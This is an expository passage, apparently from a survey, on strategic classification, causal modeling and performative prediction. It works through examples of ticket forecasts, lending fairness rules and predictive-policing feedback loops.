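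The reason is simple with only two variables. If $Y := g(X) + U_Y$ and $X$ affects $Y$, then $g$ can't be constant, so moving everyone to the value of $X$ where $g$ is highest must raise the average of $Y$.

The assumption fails for $Y := \varepsilon X$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with an average of 0. An example is a fair bet in which $X$ is the stake and $Y$ is the amount won or lost. A stake of 3 wins or loses 3, and a stake of 10 wins or loses 10. The stake affects the result, but no choice of stake raises the average above 0. The oracle would correctly return "Fail", and anyone following the proof would draw the arrow backwards. If the assumption holds for only some links, the method still works for those.

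### Prices that reveal causes

Miller and colleagues have a parallel result about cost functions. They call a cost function *outcome-monotonic* if a change is free exactly when it doesn't raise a person's expected label, and changes that raise the expected label more always cost more. They trace this idea to several earlier papers, including the study of social burden by Milli and colleagues.

Anyone who could always construct such a function from data could also find the direction of every arrow in a known skeleton. The proof again takes one link at a time, treating $X_j$ as the label and allowing changes only to $X_i$. If the arrow runs from $X_j$ to $X_i$, changing $X_i$ cannot raise the label, so every change has zero cost. If it runs from $X_i$ to $X_j$, at least one change has a positive cost.

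Sometimes a single cost function reveals most of the causal graph. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the records also contain features that aren't causes. Starting from zero, we can calculate the cost of raising each feature by one unit and of lowering it by one unit. A feature has a positive effect on the label if raising it has a nonzero cost, has a negative effect if lowering it does, and isn't a cause if neither does. With ten features, this takes 20 calculations.

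This result doesn't fit the work on social burden very well. In the model of Milli and colleagues, costs depend on how good a risk a person appears to be, which a lender can estimate from old records without knowing the causal graph, whereas outcome-monotonic costs depend on how good a risk the person becomes. The two differ in cases of pure gaming, which Milli and colleagues were studying. For example, a customer who moves money between two accounts looks like a better risk without becoming one. The social burden model assigns a cost to this, but an outcome-monotonic cost function assigns none.

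### How much of the title is true

The title *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* is broader than the paper's theorems. In the original game of Hardt and colleagues, adaptation never changes the label. Horowitz and Rosenfeld derive that game as the special case of their own model in which no feature is causal. This is an assumption about causes, but Hardt and colleagues make it openly, and their lender can use it without having to discover any causal relationships. The title better describes the work on improvement, where designers like Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher rely on causal knowledge without calling it that.

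Even where it applies, the theorem is about a procedure that gets every case right. A company can reward open-source work and end up with better engineers without having learned a causal graph. It may have been lucky, or it may always reward open-source work without thinking about it, a policy that succeeds wherever the work causes skill and fails everywhere else. If applicants changed several things at once, a success shows only that at least one of the changes mattered.

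The proof also queries the oracle about cases that no employer would care about. To find the direction of an arrow between two features, it treats one of them, such as employment history, as the quality to improve. A company could be very good at making its applicants more skilled without knowing how to improve their employment history.

The theorem also assumes that the skeleton is known and that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. The independence assumption would fail if a bank didn't record income, because income affects both account activity and repayment.

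Later writers have tended to overstate the result. Podimata describes designing good incentives as "equivalent" to identifying the causal model, but the proof shows only that someone who can design good incentives can also recover the causal graph. The graph alone isn't enough to design good incentives, since a designer also needs to know whether an effect is positive or negative and what people will find worth doing. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, call the result a "hardness result" and get around it by trying out decision rules and watching how people respond.

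Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se". The only barrier they see is the familiar one that observational data often fit more than one causal graph. They conclude that attempts to encourage improvement are unlikely to succeed without some causal reasoning. This is a sensible reading of the theorem, but "unlikely" is a judgement about practice, and a proof about a perfect oracle can't establish it. The best support for that judgement is the long record of failed incentive schemes that they cite.

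### Who improves, and who is judged correctly

$I(f)$ is an average, so it can be positive while many people get worse. In the example of the employer who hires on test scores, suppose that practice makes a higher score easier to get for 70% of applicants and harder for the other 30%. The larger group gains 0.75 in skill and the smaller group loses 0.75. The average gain is 0.3, so the test counts as incentivizing improvement. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for people with a particular set of features, which would reveal the loss if group membership could be determined from those features.

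Choosing the scoring rule that produces the greatest total improvement can lower the true quality of some groups, even when the decision-maker knows exactly how each feature affects quality. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a model where people can't see the rule and work it out from the results of friends and acquaintances, so different groups learn about different parts of it. Bechavod and colleagues proved that every group improves if changing their features takes similar effort across groups, or if what the groups know about the rule hardly overlaps.

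A change can also improve the label and still not be the change people want. Efthymiou and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants a lower predicted risk of heart disease. A better diet and medication both lower cholesterol, which is a cause of heart disease, so both count as improvement. But a doctor may prefer the diet because the drugs have side effects.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld object that research on improvement conflates the fact that labels can change with the wish that they change for the better. For a lender that only wants accurate predictions, any change in labels is a problem, even an improvement, because a refused applicant who becomes a good borrower counts as a prediction error. They show that the most accurate rule can differ from the rule that improves people most.

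In favourable cases, one rule achieves both. Suppose a lender knows only that the cutoff for repaying lies between 10 and 11, and that applicants can genuinely improve by up to one point. If it sets the bar at 11, everyone who starts at 10 or above will climb to 11 and repay, and everyone below 10 will be correctly refused. The lender makes no mistakes, even though it never learns the exact cutoff. Cases like this underlie a finding in *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) that learning a good rule can be easier when people improve than when they don't respond at all. Learning can also be harder when people improve than when they only game.

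*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version that allows for causes the lender can't see. Suppose everyone with an income score of 12 or more repays, nobody below 8 does, and repayment between those scores depends on hidden circumstances. If a loan is worth the effort of raising one's score by four points, a bar of 12 leads everyone scoring from 8 to 12 to raise their income enough that they are sure to repay.

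The rule keeps working if people become more eager for loans, because anyone who reaches 12 is a good borrower. By contrast, the bar of 13 in the gaming example was right for a loan worth three points, but if the loan were worth four, people who started at 9 would reach the bar and default.

This still burdens some applicants, since a person at 9 who would have repaid anyway now has to gain three points. Góis and colleagues argue that applicants can still be better off in the long run, once the later harms of gaming are weighed against its immediate benefit. They tested their theory only on synthetic data, and their lender knows from the start which features are causal.

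## Modelling the response without a causal graph

Lenders rarely know from the start which features cause repayment. Perdomo and colleagues study what a decision-maker can achieve without that knowledge. They do not specify why people respond to a model, and assume little more than that similar models lead to similar data.

For example, a ticket website might announce the probability $p$ that a concert will sell out. Fans who see a high forecast hurry to buy, so the true probability becomes, say, $0.3 + 0.5p$. The website doesn't know this formula, but after enough similar concerts it can see how often they sell out under a given forecast.

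### A function from models to data

The *distribution map* is a function that takes any model a decision-maker could deploy and returns the data distribution that would follow. Perdomo and colleagues write it $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The website's model has one parameter, $p$, and $\mathcal{D}(p)$ assigns "sold out" a probability of $0.3 + 0.5p$. For a bank, $\theta$ might be the weights on dozens of features, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ would be the joint distribution of features and repayment among its customers.

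The map still represents a causal effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the result of an intervention that sets the model to $\theta$ in some underlying causal graph. But a bank that knew the map could predict the result of deploying each model without knowing anything about that graph.

Their main assumption limits how strongly the data can react. A map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if, for any two models,

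$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon \,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Raising the website's forecast by 0.1 raises the probability of selling out by 0.05, so its $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Podimata notes that smoothness assumptions of this kind replace the individual utilities used in strategic classification.

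The basic map also has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that loan applicants may take years to work out how to respond to a new model. Later versions of the framework therefore make the next distribution depend on both the model and the current distribution.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

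Suppose the website starts by announcing 0.3. Concerts then sell out 45% of the time, so the website retrains on the new records and announces 0.45. Now they sell out 52.5% of the time, so it announces 0.525, and so on.

| Forecast | Probability of selling out | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.2475 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

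Retraining takes the forecast towards 0.6, where it can stop, because concerts sell out 60% of the time when the website announces 60%. This forecast is performatively stable, since retraining on the data it produces gives the same forecast back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all when each model is scored on the data it produces. In symbols, with $\ell$ for the loss and $z$ for a case,

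$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The website's error is $0.3 - 0.1p$, so the optimal forecast is $p = 1$. Announcing a certain sell-out gives an error of 0.20, even though one concert in five then fails to sell out.

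Retraining would never lead the website to a forecast of 1. When it forecasts 0.6, concerts sell out 60% of the time, and on those records a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.40. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce give no reason to change them. The website can confirm that 0.6 is stable by refitting on its current records, but it would need to know what happens under every other forecast to confirm that 1 is optimal.

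Economists discussed stable forecasts long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that some published forecast will come true as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If we plot the outcome against the forecast, both from 0 to 1, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

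### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss of a new model $\theta$ into two terms. If $\phi$ is the model in use now, and $R(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the average loss of $\theta$ on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, then

$$R(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{R(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - R(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

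The learning term measures how well the new model fits today's data, and the steering term measures how much the loss changes because the data shift.

When the website raises its forecast from 0.6 to 1, its error on the current data rises from 0.24 to 0.40. The new forecast then raises the probability of selling out from 0.6 to 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.20. The net gain of 0.04 comes entirely from steering. The concerts have become easier to predict, even though the forecast describes them less accurately than before.

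Ordinary retraining also changes the data. Going from 0.3 to 0.45 reduces the error by 0.0225, but people's response then raises it by 0.0075. Retraining chooses a model for its fit to existing data, whereas a search for the optimal model also takes into account how the model will affect people. Safety researchers object to rewarding a system for influencing people, and the possible gain from doing so depends on the system's *performative power*, which is how much it can influence them.

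### When retraining settles down

Retraining doesn't always converge as neatly as it does for the website. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which it will. Two of them concern the loss:

- It is *$\gamma$-strongly convex*, so its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit that the model's parameters move.
- It is *$\beta$-smooth*, so its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit that the data or the parameters move.

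If the map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

To see why, take two models a distance $d$ apart. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slope of the average loss at any given model differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ between the two datasets. At the best fit to the first dataset, the slope is zero on that dataset and therefore at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ on the second. Because the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance, the best fit to the second dataset can't be more than $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away. If that is less than $d$, retraining has brought the two models closer together.

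For the website, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the limit on $\varepsilon$ is 1. Its sensitivity is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to 0.6, as the table shows.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose a parameter $\theta$ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $y\theta$, which has no curvature. Retraining from a positive parameter gives −1, and retraining from a negative one gives 1, so the parameter alternates between the two forever, however weakly the outcome responds to it.

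The same paper shows that stable and optimal models can be at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. Moving away from a stable model worsens fit at least in proportion to the square of the distance, while the gain from steering grows at most in proportion to the distance, so beyond some point the worse fit outweighs the gain. For the website, the limit is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.4. These are large distances on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result is reassuring only when people respond weakly.

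### Strong and sudden responses

Many responses are too strong for the theorem to apply. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that finding even one stable model can become intractable when the response is just above the theorem's limit. Even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly, the problem is then in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The hard cases involve many parameters, so a one-number forecast does not show how they behave.

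Some situations are easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can converge at a higher sensitivity when only part of the data reacts to the model, although outside changes can then move the stable point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes with a fixed part, such as the quality of a video, and a part proportional to the prediction. The website's formula has this form, with a fixed part of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.5.

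The website can work out both numbers from two rounds of retraining. Its forecast rose by 0.15 and then by 0.075, and the ratio of the second rise to the first is the feedback, 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.3 from 0.45 gives the fixed part, 0.3. The website can then set its forecast directly to the stable value, $0.3/(1-0.5) = 0.6$, without further retraining. This method fails if the response itself changes between rounds.

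Hardt also shows that adding a penalty for large predictions can make retraining converge under strong feedback. Suppose people watch a video for 3 minutes plus 1.5 times the predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Starting from a prediction of 3 minutes, retraining gives 7.5, then 14.25, and the predictions keep growing. With a penalty equal to the square of the prediction, the prediction settles at 6 minutes.

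People then watch for 12 minutes, so the prediction is far too low, but it is still useful for ranking. A video with a fixed part of 6 minutes would settle at 12, and the platform would correctly rate it twice as good. But if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, the ranking can also be wrong.

Sudden responses break the sensitivity assumption. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can make a large difference to a student.

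In an extreme version, every student with a forecast below 50% gets help and graduates, and every student at 50% or above gets no help and doesn't graduate. No single forecast is stable in this case. If the school predicts 0% for everyone, everyone graduates, so it retrains and predicts 100%. Then nobody graduates, and it goes back to predicting 0%.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the school choose among several models at random. It could give half the students a forecast of 50% and the other half 49.9%. Half of all the students would graduate, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on the combined records. They proved that a *no-regret* algorithm, one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight, always produces a stable mixture like this. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond. Gradient descent, which adjusts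 the model in small steps, is a no-regret algorithm under standard conditions on the loss.

The original method may have to deploy a great many models to reach stability, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce the number. But the extreme example also shows that stability guarantees little, because the school's stable mixture decides by lottery which students get the help that they all need.

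### Strategic classification as a special case

Strategic classification fits into this framework as one particular map. To produce a case from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$:

1. Draw a person with features $x$ and label $y$ from the original population.
2. Replace $x$ with the person's best response to the model.
3. Keep $y$ as it was.

Hardt and colleagues' lender is then looking for the performatively optimal model, the rule that is most accurate after everybody has responded. Using the noisy responses of Jagadeesan and colleagues would change the second step. Modelling improvement means changing the third step, because the label must now change with the features, and specifying how it changes requires the causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues describe.

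A lender could avoid this by observing the map instead of writing it down. It could try a rule and wait to see whether more people repay. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a lender sees its applicants' new features immediately and may have to wait years to see who defaults. Until then, customers who save more can look the same as those who just move money between accounts.

Even a complete map would not show which people changed, so it can hide losses just as an average improvement can. If 10 more customers in every 100 repay under a new rule, 10 people may have become reliable, or 20 may have done so while 10 good customers overstretched themselves to meet the rule and defaulted.

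The map also covers only deployed models. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework therefore can't define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. Miller and colleagues' measure of improvement needs a similar baseline, the label a person would have without adapting.

The evidence for the framework is mostly mathematical. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but they simulated how applicants would respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Collecting one would require deploying many models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical.

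### Predictions that change only the outcome

A school's prediction doesn't change a student's past test scores, but it may bring her extra help and so affect whether she graduates. Kim and Perdomo (2023) call this *outcome performativity* in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. It reintroduces a small causal graph, with arrows from the features to the prediction and from both to the outcome. The concert forecast is an example without any features. Outcome performativity doesn't cover strategic classification, because people change their features in that setting.

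Accuracy can be an odd goal in this setting, because even a well-founded warning that a student will drop out turns out false if the school's help works. Kim and Perdomo therefore distinguish losses that reward accurate forecasts from losses that reward a particular outcome. A concert promoter who only wants full halls would announce a probability of 1, while a fan who hopes for spare tickets would announce 0. Someone who wants the announced probability to be accurate would choose 0.6.

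Kim and Perdomo proved that a single predictor can serve many such goals. Their *performative omnipredictor* estimates the probability of the outcome under each possible decision, and each user then picks the decision that minimises their own expected loss. The predictor only has to be right about whatever is relevant to the losses and decision rules under consideration.

Fitting a standard model isn't always enough. In a version of their example, there are two kinds of student and two kinds of help. Each kind of student has an 80% chance of graduating with the right help and a 20% chance with the wrong help. If the school assigns help at random, half of each kind of student graduate, and so do half of those who receive each kind of help. A model that adds separate effects for the kind of student and the kind of help would predict a 50% chance for everyone, so the school couldn't use it to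 choose which help to give each student.

Kim and Perdomo learn an omnipredictor from data in which decisions were assigned at random. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) instead uses records of earlier predictions and treats each prediction as one more feature that may affect the outcome.

Outcome performativity also makes *calibrated* forecasts easier to find. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 60% happen 60% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an efficient method can always find calibrated forecasts in this setting, even if outcomes respond abruptly to the forecasts, provided that the forecasts can be random.

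However, Perdomo also proved that a calibrated forecast can have the highest loss of all. For example, if the concert formula is changed to $0.2 + 0.6p$, retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which is calibrated and stable but has an error of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower error, down to 0.20 for a forecast of 0 or 1, but also states a false probability.

### Changing people and learning from them

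A company usually learns from a sample and then deploys its model more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well this works when people inside and outside the sample react to the predictions. One of their examples is a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers' reactions make the predictions come true, while everyone else's make them wrong.

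Rodemann and colleagues proved upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows. Another rises with the share of the sample whose data change in response to predictions, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this part if that share stays the same. They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

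They illustrated this with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them (about 3%). If these changes were responses to a model, then with 95% confidence, a retrained model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most about 0.3. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this margin, and the response accounts for the rest. The margin is wide, since a forecast of 50% for everybody would have a loss of only 0.69. A real application would also need records of past predictions, which are rarely available.

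The actual error may be much smaller than these limits. If fans in every city respond to the ticket website in the same way, the website can learn the formula in one city and use it everywhere. The limits are loose because Rodemann and colleagues assume little about how people respond. With more specific assumptions, the influence of predictions can even make learning easier. In a traffic example in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025), the complexity of the models under consideration adds less to the limit on the error than it would if drivers ignored the predictions.

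If we don't know how people respond, each round of retraining on a changed sample can loosen the guarantee for the resulting model, so the first model has the tightest guarantee. But the later rounds show how many people react, which helps to estimate what will happen on release. Rodemann and colleagues therefore suggest combining the first model with what the later samples show about the response.

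Their limits cover only the accuracy of predictions. In a simulation with 41,585 German job seekers, they assumed that training always leads to a job and varied the share of people who received it from 1% to 50%. The guarantee became weaker as more people were trained, even though they all found work.

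## Following groups through repeated decisions

A lender can predict repayment accurately and still leave its borrowers worse off. Liu and colleagues measure a loan policy's effect on a group by the change in the group's average credit score after its loans come due.

### What loans do to a group's average score

Suppose a share $\pi(x)$ of a group has score $x$, and the bank lends to a fraction $\tau(x)$ of the people with that score. If $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in score for someone who starts at $x$ and gets a loan, the group's average score changes by

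$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

In their study of credit data, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower's score is therefore expected to rise only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A bank that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default expects a profit only if that chance is above 80%. Because the bank's threshold is higher, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. But it also turns away people with a 70% chance of repaying, whose scores would rise on average if they got a loan.

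In a hypothetical example, a disadvantaged group consists of five equal-sized subgroups, whose members repay loans with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. A bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Repayment probability of the last people added | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12 |
| 60% | 60% | +9 |
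| 80% | 40% | −3 |
| 100% | 30% | −19.5 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the *outcome curve*. A profit-maximising bank would stop lending at 20%. The group's average rises most at 40%, is unchanged at 75%, and falls beyond that.

Now suppose a regulator requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate, a rule called *demographic parity*. In the other group, 80% of people repay with probability 95% and the rest with probability 50%, so the bank would like to lend to 80% of them. It can equalise the rates by lending more to one group, less to the other, or both, and it chooses the option that costs it least. If the groups are the same size, the bank lends to 40% of each, and the disadvantaged group's average rises by 12 points instead of 10.5. If the disadvantaged group is only 18% of the population, turning away good borrowers in the large group would cost the bank more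 than defaults in the small one. The bank then lends to 80% of each group, and the disadvantaged group's average falls by 3 points.

Another rule, *equal opportunity*, requires the bank to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. With the 18% group, the bank would then lend to about 78% of the disadvantaged group, which would lower that group's average by about 2 points. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can raise a group's average, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither rule is always better than the other. Under equal opportunity, a bank can even lend to fewer disadvantaged people than it would if it only wanted profit.

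Liu and colleagues then applied the rules to the 2003 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues also used, with black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as the rest. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered black borrowers' average score. Profit maximisation did not lower it, and equal opportunity had about the same effect as profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered black borrowers' average score. The scores and repayment rates are real, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75- and 150-point score changes and the bank's costs.

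The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates how likely disadvantaged applicants are to repay. It then lends them too little, so a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to overshoot. Instead of following these rules, a bank with a good forecast of $\Delta(x)$ could choose the lending rate that raises the group's average most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example that rate is 40%, at which the bank makes no profit on the disadvantaged group.

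### Crime records that follow the patrols

Loans change borrowers' finances, but a police department can distort its own records without changing how anyone behaves. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B.
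2. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 20% of days in A and 40% in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so A should get a third of them. The records start in the correct ratio, with 100 crimes in A and 200 in B. The table shows average results when the department sends out 300 patrols per round and updates the split after each round.

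| Round | Patrols in A and B | Crimes found in A and B | Total records for A and B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 and 200 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 100 and 200 | 20 and 80 | 120 and 280 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 90 and 210 | 18 and 84 | 138 and 364 | 27.5% |
| 3 | 82 and 218 | 16 and 87 | 154 and 451 | 25.5% |

If neighbourhood B has twice neighbourhood A's crime rate and gets twice as many patrols, it produces four times as many new crime records. Using an urn model in which each colour of ball represents a neighbourhood, Ensign and colleagues proved that the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the final split is random, and every split is equally likely when the urn starts with one ball of each colour.

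Their repair is to draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and to record the crime only if the two colours differ. In the first round, the department would keep two thirds of the 20 crimes in A and one third of the 80 in B, which is about 13 and 27. This is the correct ratio of one to two. If $a$ is A's share of the balls, the chances of recording a crime on a given day are

$$\text{A: } a \times 0.2 \times (1-a), \qquad \text{B: } (1-a) \times 0.4 \times a$$

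The factor $a(1-a)$ appears in both, so new records reflect the crime rates no matter how the department splits its patrols. The department could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so they weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reports count as much as crimes that officers find, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A about 27% of patrols in the long run.

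Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on drug crime in Oakland. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, and estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols split between them. When the urn used only crimes found by officers, it sent all patrols to the first neighbourhood, while the repaired urn settled near the correct split. They then filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, in the same way. Its forecasts remained noisy but fluctuated around the right value.

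Reweighting assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. It can't correct for officers stopping people more readily in one neighbourhood, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might fail in that case.

### Unrolling the causal graph

A credit score affects whether someone gets a loan, and the loan affects the score. This looks like a loop, which ordinary causal graphs don't allow. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, avoid the problem by giving each variable a separate copy for each time step. If $A$ is a person's group, $X_k$ their score at step $k$ and $T_k$ the bank's decision, then

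$$T_k := f_T(X_k, A, \text{noise}), \qquad X_{k+1} := f_X(X_k, T_k, A, \text{noise})$$

Every arrow between steps now points forward in time. A new lending policy is an intervention that replaces the equation $f_T$ and leaves $f_X$ unchanged. The decision can still depend on each applicant's score, unlike when $T_k$ is set to "approve" for everybody. The model of Liu and colleagues covers one step of this graph, and Creager and colleagues extend it to many steps.

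A bank would like to know what a new policy will do before adopting it. However, it has records only from its old policy, and it knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. Suppose the old policy approved 10 of 100 low-scoring applicants at random, and 6 repaid. A regression fitted mostly to people with higher scores predicts that 80% of the low scorers would repay. Creager and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from the regression and corrects it with the cases the bank did observe:

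$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\, m(x_i) + \frac{T_i}{p(x_i)}\big(y_i - m(x_i)\big) \right]$$

Here $m$ is the regression's prediction, $p$ is the old policy's probability of approval, $T_i$ is 1 for those who got a loan and 0 for everyone else, and $y_i$ is 1 for those who repaid. The regression predicted that 8 of the 10 borrowers would repay, but only 6 did. Each borrower represents 10 applicants, so the estimate drops from 80 repayments to 60. With enough data, the method works if either $m$ or $p$ is right.

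This method fails if the old policy used a strict cutoff, because the bank has no low-scoring borrowers to learn from. It also fails if something missing from the records affected both the decision and repayment. A loan officer might have approved the 10 applicants who seemed most reliable in person, and the bank could learn little from them about the other 90. Creager and colleagues found that the method produced smaller errors than regression alone, but they tested it on simulated loans that had neither problem.

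The graph also makes it easy to add other decision-makers. In one simulation, a credit bureau raised every score below 600 to 600. This helped applicants from the disadvantaged group get loans, but if the bank's cutoff for them was below 600, it also led to more defaults and worsened the group's average outcome.

### Longer simulations and different verdicts

D'Amour and colleagues ran the lending model for many steps in *Fairness Is Not Static*, and Srinivasan (2020) describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym*. Equal opportunity widened the gap in credit scores between the groups, which fits the warning from the one-step model. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans over the whole simulation. Someone who cares mainly about access to credit could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from someone who cares about scores.

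The same simulations showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and violate it overall. Suppose it approves 40% of creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 80% in the second. The first group has 100 creditworthy applicants each year, and the second has 150 and then 50. Over the two years the bank approves 120 of the first group's 200 creditworthy applicants and 100 of the second group's 200.

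Designers can aim for long-run fairness directly. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) compares a policy designed for long-run fairness with policies designed only for the present in a 200-step simulation. The long-term policy kept unfairness close to zero, with modestly lower utility than a policy that ignored fairness. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) reports that objectives based on equal opportunity left a fifth to a quarter of each simulated group without a single loan, and that the disadvantaged group's access to credit kept declining. An objective that measured fairness by outcomes instead of decisions avoided both problems.

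### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

These conclusions all depend on the equations the modeler chose. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* covers a 2020 study that found the same fairness rule can have opposite effects in different settings. Fairness rules helped when the "leg-up" people got from being accepted outweighed their loss of motivation to become qualified.

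*Equal Improvability* (2022) includes a simulation in which rejected applicants improve less. Under this assumption, three existing fairness rules, including equal opportunity, increased long-term unfairness, but the paper's proposed rule still reduced it.

Creager and colleagues tested what happens if a model wrongly assumes that a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups. Forecasts of the bank's profit stayed fairly accurate over many steps, but forecasts of each group's scores were much more sensitive to the mistake. A bank that checks its model against its own profits could therefore miss the errors that matter most for fairness.

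One response is to base the equations on evidence. *FairSense* (2025) does this in its simulations of lending, opioid risk scoring and policing, which draw on published studies of those systems. This is better than inventing the numbers, but the paper checks its results against earlier analyses, not against what later happened to people.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a stronger reply. Its algorithm, ELF, learns from data and keeps the probability of returning a classifier with an unfair delayed impact below a limit the user sets. Given enough data and some mild assumptions, it also finds a fair classifier if one exists. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that such methods reweight outcomes that have already occurred, much as the bank counted each of its 10 borrowers as 10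 applicants.

This requires no equation describing how scores change, but a lender that cares about effects after five years needs five years of records. Those records also can't show how the population would change after many rounds of an untried policy.

### When the worse-served group leaves

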